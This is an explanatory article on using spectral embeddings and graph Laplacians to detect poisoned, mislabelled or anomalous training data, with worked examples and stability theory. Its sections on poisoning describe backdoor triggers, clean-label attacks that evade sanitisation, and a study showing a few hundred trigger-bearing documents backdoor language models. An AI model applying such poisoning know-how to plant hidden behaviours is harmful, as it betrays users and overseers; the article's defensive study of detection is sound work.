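# Spectral embedding for detecting poisoned or anomalous training data

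## What are poisoned and anomalous examples, and what is a spectral embedding?

A spectral embedding gives each item in a collection a few coordinates, computed from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the similarities between items. Items that share many strong similarities end up close together. Researchers have long used these embeddings to find clusters and to plot complicated data in two or three dimensions. They also use them to inspect training data, the examples a machine-learning model learns from. If most of the examples follow a regular pattern, the ones that break it may be mistakes, or somebody may have planted them deliberately.

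Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training examples to change what the trained model does. An anomaly, or outlier, is an example that does not fit the pattern of the rest, whether or not anyone intended it. Many anomalies are not poison, and a careful attacker will try to make poisoned examples that are not anomalous. How well a spectral embedding, which maps examples by their similarity, can help detect poison therefore depends largely on how much of the poison is anomalous.

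### Kinds of bad data

The most common problem is scattered noise, such as a faulty sensor reading, a blurred photograph or a typing error. The survey *Anomaly Detection in Univariate Time-series* (2020) calls this attribute noise, which corrupts the recorded values, and separates it from class noise, which corrupts the label. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, give the standard model of attribute noise, which treats each recorded point as a true value plus a random displacement that averages to zero and favours no direction. Such noise thickens a thin sheet of data into a cloud and leaves a few points far from it.

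A label error doesn't change the example itself. In a map built only from the images, a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" sits among the other cats and looks normal. It stands out when the defender compares its label with those of its neighbours, or maps all the "dog" examples separately. Such errors are common even in famous datasets. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports wrong labels on 11.1% of the 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using a later human relabelling as the correct answer.

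Cleaning can harm a dataset by removing rare but valid examples. Ruff and colleagues mention the LaPerm, an unusual breed of cat, and the cancer patient who survives for a very long time, whose record may be the most informative one in the file. These examples form thin strands or small clumps at the edge of the data, where noise also ends up, so they are hard to tell apart from errors in practice. Guo collected the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 classifiers in one test got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label and 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% were genuinely hard images, with one object and a correct label.

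Medical images pose a similar problem. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares a harmless mole mislabeled "melanoma" with a harmless mole that is correctly labeled but hard to recognise. The uncertainty of the model's predictions was not enough to tell them apart. Label-error detection can also remove too many examples from minority classes. In the experiments in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025), detectors tended to give these examples low trust scores unless the experimenters first calibrated the detectors by adjusting the model's confidence to match how often it is right.

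Poisoned examples are planted deliberately, by attackers with different goals. Some attackers want to lower a model's accuracy across the board, in what is called an availability or indiscriminate attack. The simplest method is to flip labels, which looks like ordinary label error except that the attacker can choose the flips that do the most damage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), describes a subtler method: attackers wrote spam full of words that occur in legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it began to block legitimate mail. Availability attacks are noticeable because they lower the model's measured accuracy.

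A backdoor is a behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that began this line of work, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), also describes triggers blended over the whole image and triggers that are meaningful objects, such as sunglasses on a face. Since all the poisoned examples share a trigger, they may form a tight clump. Ruff and colleagues call this a group anomaly, meaning a set of related points that is anomalous as a group even though each point might look normal alone. Whether the clump is visible depends on how the examples are represented. When the coordinates are pixel values,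 a small patch hardly moves an image, so the clump may not show.

Clean-label poison consists of examples whose labels look correct to a human reader. It suits an attacker who can submit examples but can't control how the victim labels them. One method, feature collision, changes an image imperceptibly so that a trained network's internal representation of it is close to that of the image the attacker wants misclassified. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) describes another method, which requires every poisoned point to stay close to a clean point of the same class. This is close to the worst case for a detector that looks for points far from clean data.

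### What the attacker and the defender know and control

Cinà and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Capability means being able to add or change a limited number of training examples, with or without control of their labels. A backdoor attacker must also be able to place the trigger in a later input. Knowledge ranges from black-box (almost none) to white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, the model and possibly the defence. NIST recommends studying white-box attackers, though they may be rare, because they represent the worst case.

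The defender may have up to four things: the suspect training data, a separate set known to be clean, control of the training procedure, and access to the model's parameters. Spectral detection is a form of training-data sanitisation, which removes harmful points before the final training run. It needs the suspect data and a way to compare examples, but it does not strictly need a clean reference set, which is a large part of its appeal. The comparison often uses learned features, which are the vectors a trained network computes for examples at one of its inner layers. In that case, the defender must also consider what that network was trained on.

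Sanitisation rests on the premise, in NIST's account, that poisoned samples typically differ from regular ones. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) sets out the matching statistical problem. The data come from a mixture

P = (1 − ε) P_in + ε P_out, with 0 < ε < ½,

where P_in is the unknown distribution of normal examples, P_out is arbitrary, and ε is the share of bad ones. The detector must give every example a score such that the top εn of the n examples are exactly the bad ones. As a description of accidents this is reasonable. As a description of poison it has two weak points. "Arbitrary" includes the case where P_out looks just like P_in, and then no score can work. The formula also has every point drawn independently, whereas an attacker may look at the clean data first and place the poison to suit.

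The poisoning rate ε is usually unknown and may be tiny. Studies of contaminated data typically consider levels from 0% to 20%, according to *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025), but attacks can succeed at far lower rates. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document held some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Success depended on the number of poisoned documents and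 hardly at all on their share of the data, so a bigger dataset offers little protection by dilution.

Testing the finished model is a poor substitute for inspecting the data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the poisoned models never produced the attacker's output on prompts without the trigger and performed as well as clean ones.

### The manifold assumption

Detecting an out-of-place point requires some assumption about where points should lie. The manifold assumption is that clean data lie on or near a smooth surface of much lower dimension than the space in which they are recorded. Belkin and Niyogi (2001) motivate this assumption in *Laplacian Eigenmaps and Spectral Techniques for Embedding and Clustering* with photographs of a fixed object taken by a moving camera. Each photograph has as many coordinates as pixels, but the collection varies only in as many ways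 as the camera can move.

Corrupted examples are easier to detect when clean data lies near a low-dimensional surface. One of Belkin and Niyogi's test sets contains images of bars on a grid of 40 × 40 pixels. Each image has 1,600 coordinates, but for a bar of fixed size and direction, the two numbers that give its position determine the whole image. These images therefore lie on a two-dimensional surface. If noise that favours no direction displaces one of them, on average 2/1,600 of the squared displacement runs along the surface and the remaining 99.9% points away from it, so random corruption almost always moves the image off the surface. If clean data filled all 1,600 dimensions evenly, corruption could not be detected this way.

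This argument applies mainly to random displacement. A mislabelled picture of a cat is still on the surface of cat pictures. A picture of a rare breed may lie on a part of the surface with so few examples that it looks like empty space. An attacker can also choose points on the surface.

### Building the embedding

The usual construction is the Laplacian eigenmap of Belkin and Niyogi. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (von Luxburg, 2007) derives its properties in detail. The construction starts from a feature vector xᵢ for each of n examples, containing either raw measurements or learned features.

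The method builds a **neighbourhood graph**, with one node per example and an edge from each example to its k nearest neighbours. The relation is not always mutual, because a remote point's nearest neighbour usually has other points closer to it. The common fix is to keep an edge between two points if either is among the other's k nearest. A stricter variant requires both to be, and some later methods keep the edges directed.

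**Weights.** Each edge gets a weight that falls with distance, usually the Gaussian

wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / t),

where t sets the scale. Two examples at a distance of √t get weight 0.37. At three times that distance the weight is about 0.0001, which is next to no link. Pairs without an edge get zero. The table of all the weights is the affinity matrix W.

**Degrees and the Laplacian.** The degree dᵢ of a node is the sum of the weights of its edges, and D is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W. Its use comes from an identity that holds for any list of numbers f = (f₁, …, fₙ), one number per node:

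fᵀLf = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)².

The right-hand side is a roughness penalty. It grows when two nodes joined by a strong edge get different numbers, but very little if the edge is weak.

**The random walk.** Dividing each row of W by the node's degree gives P = D⁻¹W. Its entries are probabilities: a walker at node i steps to node j with chance wᵢⱼ/dᵢ. The matrix I − P, which equals D⁻¹L, is the random-walk version of the normalised Laplacian. (Conventions vary. Some authors give the name Laplacian to a matrix whose largest eigenvalues do the work that the smallest do here.)

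**Eigenvectors and coordinates.** An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the factor is its eigenvalue λ. For I − P the condition (I − P)f = λf is the same as Lf = λDf. Multiplying both sides by fᵀ and rearranging gives

λ = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)² / Σᵢ dᵢ fᵢ².

So the eigenvalue is the roughness of its eigenvector f, relative to the eigenvector's size. It can be low only if f changes little across strong edges. The smoothest eigenvector is constant, with λ = 0, and contains no information about the data. Every later eigenvector must satisfy Σᵢ dᵢfᵢ = 0, so it is positive at some nodes and negative at others. To keep roughness low, it changes mostly across weak edges, where a change adds less roughness than the same change across a strong edge.

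The spectral embedding drops the constant eigenvector and keeps the next m. The coordinates of example i are the i-th entries of these m eigenvectors. Authors scale the coordinates differently. As *Spectral clustering under degree heterogeneity* (2021) points out, the scaling only stretches the axes and often makes no difference to clustering, though it does affect any score that sums squared coordinates.

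### Two triangles

A graph of six nodes is small enough to solve by hand. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle with edge weights of 1, nodes 4, 5 and 6 form another, and an edge of weight 0.1 joins node 3 to node 4. The two triangles are mirror images, and nodes 1 and 2 have identical positions. It is therefore natural to look for an eigenvector of the form (a, a, b, −b, −a, −a). Writing out (I − P)f = λf for nodes 1 and 3 gives

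a − (a + b)/2 = λa

b − (2a − 0.1b)/2.1 = λb.

The first equation gives b = (1 − 2λ)a. Substituting this into the second gives 4.2λ² − 6.5λ + 0.2 = 0, whose smaller root is λ ≈ 0.031. With a = 1, b is about 0.937.

| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 2 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2 | 2 |
| First non-constant eigenvector | 1 | 1 | 0.937 | −0.937 | −1 | −1 |

The sign of the values separates the two triangles exactly. The values are nearly equal within each triangle and change almost entirely across the weak edge, which accounts for about 96% of the roughness. The six eigenvalues are 0, 0.031, 1.45, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.52. The wide gap after 0.031 indicates two groups and no obvious third. One eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.5 is (1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0). Its eigenvalue is large because it gives opposite values to nodes 1 and 2, which are joined by a strong edge.

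The embedding can also be understood through the random walk. In the long run, a walker who is in one triangle crosses to the other with a chance of 0.1/6.1, about 1.6%, per step. von Luxburg shows that the normalised Laplacian approximately solves the problem of finding the split that makes such crossings rarest. If the weak edge disappeared, crossing would be impossible, the graph would fall into two components, and the eigenvalue 0 would occur twice. The approximation is not guaranteed to be good in general. For the closely related eigenvectors of L, von Luxburg describes a ladder-shaped graph that could be divided evenly by cutting two edges. The method instead cuts it lengthwise, through a number of edges that grows with the ladder. Adding noisy points to the two triangles also disturbs the tidy result, which causes problems for detection.

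### Measuring a detector

Most detectors score each example, and the defender chooses a threshold and removes everything above it. The true positive rate is the share of bad examples that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of good examples that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates and never lowers either.

For example, one could flag a label as bad when all 66 classifiers in Guo's test get the image wrong. Guo's counts imply that this rule catches about 21% of the wrong labels and flags about 1.6% of the correct ones. Even at this low false positive rate, 39% of the flagged images have correct labels, because correct labels are much more numerous.

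The AUC (area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate) measures a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one. Suppose two poisoned examples score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The poisoned example scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 83%. Random guessing gives 50%, and an AUC below 50% means the detector tends to rate poisoned examples as more normal than clean ones.

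A detector with a high AUC can still be useless as a filter when poison is very rare. The largest training set in the experiments of Souly and colleagues had 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If clean documents were about as long, the set would hold roughly 155 million of them. A detector that caught all 250 poisoned documents at a false positive rate of 1% would have an AUC of at least 99%, but it would also discard about 1.5 million clean documents.

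## Why does noise distort an ordinary spectral embedding?

The two triangles in the previous section separate cleanly because their graph contains nothing else. Noise can spoil this separation by adding small groups that dominate the leading eigenvectors, by creating paths between parts of the data that should be separate, or by making the distances that determine the edge weights less distinct.

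### Small isolated groups

Suppose we add two noise points, nodes 7 and 8, to the graph. An edge of weight 1 connects them to each other, and an edge of weight 0.01 connects node 7 to node 1. The noise points are close together and far from everything else, like two copies of the same corrupted record. The two smallest non-zero eigenvalues of I − P are now 0.0056 and 0.0324.

| Node | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
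|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvector for 0.0056 | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Eigenvector for 0.0324 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.94 | −0.88 | −0.94 | −0.94 | −0.18 | −0.18 |

The first non-trivial eigenvector now mostly reflects the noise pair. The two triangles used to sit at opposite ends of that axis but are now only about 0.07 apart on it. The next eigenvector separates them instead, so a defender who kept only the first coordinate would miss the split.

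A random walker on the pair has a 0.01/2.01 chance, about 0.5%, of leaving it at each step, compared with a 1.6% chance of crossing between the triangles. Adding the chances in both directions gives what von Luxburg calls the normalised cut. It is 0.6% for a cut around the pair and 2.9% for a cut between the triangles, so the method splits off the pair instead. Normalisation is meant to discourage tiny groups, because minimising only the total weight of the cut edges often separates a single node. But it only compares the weight of a group's outside edges with the group's total degree, so a small group with very weak outside edges can still have the lowest normalised cut.

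A single noise point can do the same only if nodes have self-edges. If node 8 is removed, node 7 has only its one edge of weight 0.01. Without self-edges, a walker at node 7 has to leave at the next step, however weak that edge is. The first non-trivial eigenvalue stays at 0.031, and node 7 gets 1.03 times the coordinate of node 1, so it looks like one more member of the triangle. But Gaussian weights usually come with self-edges, which fill the diagonal of the affinity matrix, because a point's distance to itself is zero and exp(0) = 1. With a self-edge of weight 1 on every node, a walker at node 7 has only a 1% chance of leaving at each step. The first non-trivial eigenvector then separates node 7 from the other nodes, with eigenvalue 0.0099, and the triangle split comes second at 0.0221.

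Zhang and Rohe (2018), in *Understanding Regularized Spectral Clustering via Graph Conductance*, study "dangling sets", which are trees of g nodes attached to the rest of an unweighted graph by one edge. The conductance of such a set, the share of its total degree that leads outside, is 1/(2g − 1). This is 1 for a single node without a self-edge, 1/3 for a pair and 1/13 for seven nodes. In a random graph with two equal halves, where links within a half are ten times as likely as links between halves, each half has a conductance of about 1/11. Lower conductance means a better cluster, so by this measure a dangling set of seven nodes is a better cluster than half of the graph. Zhang and Rohe prove that in random graphs with a sparse fringe, the number of dangling sets grows in proportion to the number of nodes and every two of them produce at least one small eigenvalue, so collecting more data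 of the same kind does not help.

They also tested ordinary spectral clustering on 37 real networks, the largest with about 2.4 million nodes. They hid half of the edges and split each network using the other half. The smaller side of the split usually had a few hundred nodes or fewer. In some networks, none of the hidden edges connected nodes within that group, so the group was an accident of which edges were sampled. These were mostly sparse networks. A neighbourhood graph differs somewhat because each node has at least k edges, which rules out thin trees, but a tight clump of more than k points can still break away completely and add another eigenvalue of 0.

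This is partly useful for finding anomalies, because the noise pair now has its own axis. But a small clump of rare, valid examples also gets its own axis. If there are hundreds of clumps, they take up the leading eigenvectors, and the main structure of the data appears only in later ones.

### False paths

Noise points can also fall between two surfaces. A k-nearest-neighbour graph connects a stray point to its k nearest neighbours however far away they are, and some may lie on each surface. Suppose one noise point lies between the original two triangles, with edges of weight 0.5 to nodes 3 and 4. The first non-trivial eigenvalue triples, from 0.031 to 0.093, and the noise point gets the coordinate 0, halfway between the triangles. Three such points raise the eigenvalue to 0.17. The gap that marked two separate groups shrinks, although no single edge looks suspicious. The test with two half-cylinders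 in the next section has the same problem on a larger scale.

*Recovering Manifold Structure Using Ollivier-Ricci Curvature* (2024) calls such links shortcut edges and notes that, in its model of noisy sampling, they occur with non-zero probability at any positive noise level. How much harm they do depends on how the method uses the graph. In *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023) added ten random edges to a neighbourhood graph of 1,000 points around a noisy circle. Shortest-path distances changed drastically, because a single edge across the circle can shorten many routes. Effective resistance, which treats edges as electrical conductors and measures the resistance between two nodes, hardly changed because it depends on all the paths between them. Spectral methods share this averaging, so merging two surfaces takes a substantial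 bridge of noise, not just a stray edge or two.

### Distances in high dimension

Noise can ruin the graph even when there are no outliers and every point is only slightly wrong in each coordinate. Let each of the d coordinates of each point receive independent noise of mean zero and variance σ². The difference between two noisy points then contains noise of variance 2σ² in every coordinate, and the squares add up:

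average of ‖(xᵢ + eᵢ) − (xⱼ + eⱼ)‖² = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² + 2σ²d,

where eᵢ and eⱼ are the noise vectors. The first term on the right stays the same when the surface sits in a larger space, but the second grows with every added coordinate.

Damrich and colleagues use a test set of points on a circle of radius 1 in 50 dimensions, with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.25 in each coordinate. The noise adds 2 × 0.0625 × 50 = 6.25 to the average squared distance between two points, while the largest squared distance on the clean circle is 4. With 1,000 evenly spaced points, opposite points on the clean circle are about 320 times as far apart as adjacent ones. With the noise, they are typically only about 1.3 times as far apart.

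Noise changes which neighbours are nearest because it increases the squared distance by a different amount for each pair of points. For Gaussian noise and two nearby points, the standard deviation of this increase is about σ²√(8d), which here is 1.25. On the clean circle, two points with a squared distance of 1.25 are 68 degrees apart. The nearest neighbours in the noisy data therefore come from a wide arc around the true position. They still carry some information, because points on the far side of the circle are less likely to be chosen, but the fine ordering is lost.

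*Connection graph Laplacian methods can be made robust to noise* (El Karoui and Wu, 2014) extends the calculation to noise that differs from point to point. The squared distance between two points then increases by approximately the sum of their total noise variances. As a result, points with little noise become nearest neighbours of many others, and very noisy points are rarely chosen. Inflated distances also make self-edges more harmful. In the circle example with a Gaussian scale of t = 1, the average inflation multiplies the weight between two points by exp(−6.25), about 0.002, but leaves each self-edge at 1. The walker then hardly moves, and all the eigenvalues are close to zero. El Karoui and Wu remove the self-edges so that a factor common to the remaining weights cancels when each row of W is divided by its sum.

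Levin and Lyzinski (2016) prove in *Laplacian Eigenmaps from Sparse, Noisy Similarity Measurements* that the embedding is approximately recoverable when the errors in the similarities are independent and average to zero, even if many similarities are missing. Noise in the points themselves violates both conditions, because it increases distances on average and moving one point changes all of its edges together. *Impact of signal-to-noise ratio and bandwidth on graph Laplacian spectrum* (2020) finds that the clean spectrum can still be extracted from noisy high-dimensional data, but only if the signal-to-noise ratio and Gaussian scale are suitable.

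### Why small gaps make eigenvectors unstable

The standard tool for judging how far a disturbance can move the eigenvectors is the Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that needs only the eigenvalues of the undisturbed matrix. Let M be the clean matrix and M̃ the noisy one, both symmetric. (The normalised Laplacian has a symmetric form with the same eigenvalues.) Take the space spanned by the first ℓ eigenvectors of each. Then the largest angle Θ between the two spaces satisfies

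sin Θ ≤ 2‖M̃ − M‖ / (λ_{ℓ+1} − λ_ℓ),

where ‖M̃ − M‖ is the most by which the disturbance can stretch a vector of length 1. In words, the possible rotation is proportional to the size of the disturbance and inversely proportional to the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped.

A two-by-two matrix shows why noise turns eigenvectors more when their eigenvalues are close. If the diagonal entries are 0.030 and 0.034 and the others are zero, the eigenvectors point along the two axes. Changing both zeros to 0.004 turns the eigenvectors by 32 degrees. If the diagonal entries were 1 apart, the same change would turn them by 0.2 degrees. When the two eigenvalues are equal, any pair of perpendicular directions can serve as eigenvectors, so an arbitrarily small disturbance can select a different pair.

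In the eight-node graph with the noise pair, the constant eigenvector and the next two have eigenvalues of 0, 0.0056 and 0.0324, and the fourth eigenvalue is about 1.45. A disturbance of size 0.05 can rotate the space spanned by those three eigenvectors by at most about 4 degrees. For the space spanned by the first two alone, the theorem's upper bound on the sine of the angle is 3.7. A sine can't exceed 1, so this bound gives no information about whether the pair or the triangle split comes first, or how they mix. An anomaly score that uses the whole three-dimensional space is therefore much safer than one that uses a single coordinate.

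The bound is a worst case over all symmetric disturbances. *Measuring the stability of spectral clustering* (2019) points out that noise in the edge weights can only turn one graph Laplacian into another. It therefore measures stability by the smallest change to the weights of the same graph that makes two neighbouring eigenvalues equal. A large gap between eigenvalues is thus good evidence of stability, but a small one does not prove that an embedding will change.

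Ageev and Aizenbud (2026), in *Spectral Stability and Convergence of the Unnormalized Graph Laplacian*, take a large random sample from a smooth, closed surface, add noise that moves every point by at most δ, and connect points within a radius h. If δ/h is small enough, then with high probability each of the first eigenvalues changes by at most a constant times δ/h. The space spanned by the first ℓ eigenvectors changes by at most a constant times √(δ/h), provided there is a gap after the ℓ-th eigenvalue of the surface itself. This bound holds even if some of the first ℓ eigenvalues are equal, because it applies to the whole space rather than to each eigenvector.

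The proof uses the fact that moving each point by at most δ changes any distance by at most 2δ. Both the clean and the noisy weights therefore lie between those of two other graphs, one with slightly weaker edges and one with slightly stronger edges. The leading eigenvectors of the weaker graph change little between neighbours, so their roughness is nearly the same on the stronger graph.

The displacements may be arbitrary and may depend on the clean data, so the theorem covers an attacker who moves every example slightly. It does not cover one who inserts new examples far from the surface. It is also of little use for the noisy circle above, because the noise there moves a typical point by σ√d, about 1.8, and a radius much larger than that would connect the entire circle.

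### The noise threshold

The bounds so far require noise that is small compared with the neighbourhood. Kokot, Murad and Meila (2025), in *The Noisy Laplacian*, keep the noise at a fixed size and ask which eigenvectors survive. Their noise is perpendicular to the surface, has the same distribution everywhere, and thickens the surface into a tube of radius r. In the limit of infinite data, the eigenvectors become functions on the tube. The functions with eigenvalues below λ₁ⱽ/r² match those of the clean surface with an error proportional to r, where λ₁ⱽ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the noise's Laplacian on a cross-section of radius 1.

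A circle of radius 1 thickened into a ring illustrates the threshold. If curvature across the ring is ignored, the non-constant functions that vary only around the circle have eigenvalues 1², 2², 3² and so on, each occurring twice. For a ring of width w with evenly spread noise, the smoothest function that varies only across the ring is half a cosine wave, with eigenvalue (π/w)². At w = 0.5 this is 39.5, which falls between 6² = 36 and 7² = 49, so the first twelve non-constant functions describe the circle and the thirteenth describes the noise. Halving the width quadruples the threshold, and the first twenty-four functions then describe the circle. Above the threshold, each pattern across the ring also combines with every wave around it, so functions that include noise soon outnumber those that vary only around the circle, especially when the noise has many dimensions.

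Kokot and colleagues tested this on spheres and other artificial surfaces, and on simulated configurations of three molecules with added noise. The error in the low eigenvectors grew in proportion to r. The correlation between clean and noisy eigenvectors dropped sharply at the threshold, and larger samples did not prevent the drop. The theorem covers only recovery below the threshold. They offer strong indications, but no proof, that recovery above it is impossible.

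This robustness helps recover the surface but makes anomalies harder to find. Below the threshold, the eigenvectors are almost constant across the tube, so a displaced example gets nearly the same coordinates as the clean example beneath it. Its distance from the surface appears mainly in the later eigenvectors, which people usually discard. The theorem also assumes that noise surrounds the surface evenly, so it doesn't cover the isolated pair or the bridge between triangles.

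### Tests with added outliers

Damrich and colleagues tested the effect of scattered outliers by taking 1,000 points from a noisy circle, in 2 and in 50 dimensions, and adding 50, 100 or 200 points drawn uniformly from a cube around the data. They then used persistent homology to check whether different distances still revealed the loop. This method grows a ball around each point and records how long each hole lasts before the balls fill it. The score is the relative difference in lifetime between the longest-lasting loop and the second-longest.

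Two of the distances were spectral, the diffusion distance and a corrected form of effective resistance. The diffusion distance compares where two random walkers, starting from different nodes, are likely to be after t steps. This is equivalent to multiplying each eigenvector by (1 − λ)ᵗ, which suppresses those with λ near 1. Effective resistance was corrected because in large graphs the plain form depends almost entirely on the degrees of the two nodes.

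| Distance | 2 dimensions | 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (Euclidean) | Worse with 50 outliers, much worse with 100 or 200 | Little affected by outliers, but fails under strong coordinate noise |
| Diffusion | Affected only by 200 | Declines steadily as outliers increase, but still finds the loop under strong noise |
| Effective resistance | Affected only by 200 | Best overall, with a slight decline when coordinate noise is low |

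In two dimensions, both spectral distances with 200 outliers did better than the Euclidean distance with none. A distance designed for outliers did even better and was unaffected by them, but it failed under strong noise in 50 dimensions. In 50 dimensions, outliers affect the Euclidean distance less because the cube is so large that few of them land inside the loop. The diffusion distance did worse than the Euclidean one when there were outliers but little coordinate noise.

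The design of the graph probably helped the spectral distances. Damrich and colleagues gave every edge a weight of 1 and used no self-edges, so a lone outlier could not become the kind of weakly attached group that dominates an eigenvector. Diffusion would not have removed such a group. In the eight-node example, eight steps multiply the noise pair's eigenvector by 0.96 and the triangle split by 0.77, so the pair becomes relatively more prominent. The outliers were also scattered evenly, whereas backdoor examples may be clumped. The score measures whether the loop survives the outliers, not whether a defender could identify them.

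## How do contextual and asymmetric distances separate structure from noise?

The graphs in the previous section use the distance between two points, and every edge works equally in both directions. *Contextual Distance for Data Perception* (Zhao, Lin and Tang, 2007) instead compares two points by how well each fits the points around it. It also keeps the direction of the edges, so an outlier can have an edge to a cluster with no edge back.

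### Contextual distance

The method first finds the K nearest neighbours of each point xᵢ by ordinary Euclidean distance. The point and its neighbours form its contextual set Sᵢ, which has K + 1 members. A descriptor f summarises the shape of this set as a number or a vector. The contribution of a member xⱼ is the change in the descriptor when xⱼ is removed:

δfᵢⱼ = ‖f(Sᵢ) − f(Sᵢ without xⱼ)‖.

This change is small for a point that fits the pattern and large for one that doesn't. The contextual distance from xᵢ to its neighbour xⱼ is the difference between their contributions,

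p(xᵢ → xⱼ) = |δfᵢ − δfᵢⱼ|,

where δfᵢ is the change when xᵢ itself is removed. It is a dissimilarity and not a distance in the strict mathematical sense. The value from xⱼ to xᵢ is usually different because it uses the contextual set of xⱼ, and it doesn't exist if xᵢ is not among the nearest neighbours of xⱼ.

The simplest descriptor is the centroid, the average position of the set. Removing xⱼ moves the centroid by 1/K times the distance from xⱼ to the original centroid x̄ᵢ, so

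p(xᵢ → xⱼ) = | ‖xᵢ − x̄ᵢ‖ − ‖xⱼ − x̄ᵢ‖ | / K.

If the points −1, 0 and 1 lie on a line and K = 2, the contextual set of −1 contains all three points, and their centroid is 0.

| Removed point | Centroid of the other two | Change δf | Contextual distance from −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The contextual distance from −1 to 0 is 0.5, but the distance from −1 to 1 is 0, even though 1 is farther away. The formula compares only how atypical the two points are, not where they lie, and −1 and 1 are equally atypical.

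Two equally odd neighbours therefore get the strongest possible edge, even if they are odd in opposite ways, like an overexposed photograph and an underexposed one. This helps if both are noise, because a random walker on one is more likely to step to the other than into the cluster. It does harm if one is a rare but valid example, which may be as far from the centroid as a corrupted one.

Subtracting the two contributions helps in high dimensions if noise adds about the same amount to every point's distance from the centroid, because the additions cancel. But the method still chooses neighbours by Euclidean distance, so it cannot correct errors that noise causes in the neighbour list.

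The other descriptor is the coding length, the number of bits needed to record the points in the set to within a fixed error η. For a set S of m points in d dimensions,

L(S) = ½(m + d) log₂ det(I + d/(η²m) X̄X̄ᵀ) + ½d log₂(1 + ‖x̄‖²/η²),

where x̄ is the centroid and the columns of X̄ are the points minus the centroid. Zhao and colleagues set η = √(10d/K). The determinant grows when the points spread in more directions, so a set that lies along a line or a flat sheet takes fewer bits than one that fills the space.

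For example, suppose five points lie at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a horizontal line, and a sixth lies 2.4 above the middle one. Removing the sixth point moves the centroid by 0.40, and removing either end of the line moves it by 0.41, so the ends get a slightly higher anomaly score under the centroid descriptor. Under the coding length, the sixth point scores higher, because removing it saves 2.0 bits and removing an end saves only 1.4. A defender who relies on the manifold assumption needs this second ranking, since the sixth point is the one off the line.

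### Directed edges and the random walk

Each point gets a directed edge to each of its K neighbours, with weight

wᵢⱼ = exp(−p(xᵢ → xⱼ)² / σ²).

All other weights are zero. Zhao and colleagues set σ to the mean plus three standard deviations of a random sample of contextual distances, which makes it large compared with most distances. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an edge of average contextual distance has weight exp(−1/16), about 0.94. Most edge weights are therefore close to 1, and much of the information is in which points share an edge.

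As before, dividing each row of W by its sum gives the transition matrix P of a random walk. The division cancels any overall weakness in a point's outgoing edges, so an outlier stands out by its lack of incoming ones. Every point has K outgoing edges, but a remote point may not be among any other point's nearest neighbours.

The stationary distribution π records the effect of incoming edges. Its entry πᵢ is the long-run share of time that the walker spends at point i, and πᵀP = πᵀ. On an undirected graph, πᵢ is proportional to the node's degree. On a directed graph, it can be far smaller than the degree would suggest. *Laplacians and the Cheeger Inequality for Directed Graphs* (Chung, 2005) shows this with a ring of nodes in which each node has an edge to the next, and every node except the last also has an edge to the first. From every node but the last, the walker is equally likely to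 move to the next node or return to the first, so each node gets half as many visits as the one before it. The twentieth node gets about one visit for every 524,000 to the first.

Chung's theory requires that a walker can get from every node to every other. Directed neighbourhood graphs often fail this condition. The graphs in *Generalized Dirichlet Energy and Graph Laplacians for Clustering Directed and Undirected Graphs* (2022), which connect each of N points to about log N neighbours, are an example. Zhao and colleagues therefore add a random jump, as in PageRank, Google's early method for ranking web pages:

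P ← βP + (1 − β)/n,

where the second term is added to every entry and n is the number of examples. With probability β the walker follows an edge, and otherwise it jumps to an example chosen at random. A point that nobody lists as a neighbour then gets a share of exactly (1 − β)/n.

The last step turns the directed walk into a symmetric matrix. If Φ is the diagonal matrix with the entries of π on its diagonal, then

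Θ = ½(Φ^½ P Φ^(−½) + Φ^(−½) Pᵀ Φ^½).

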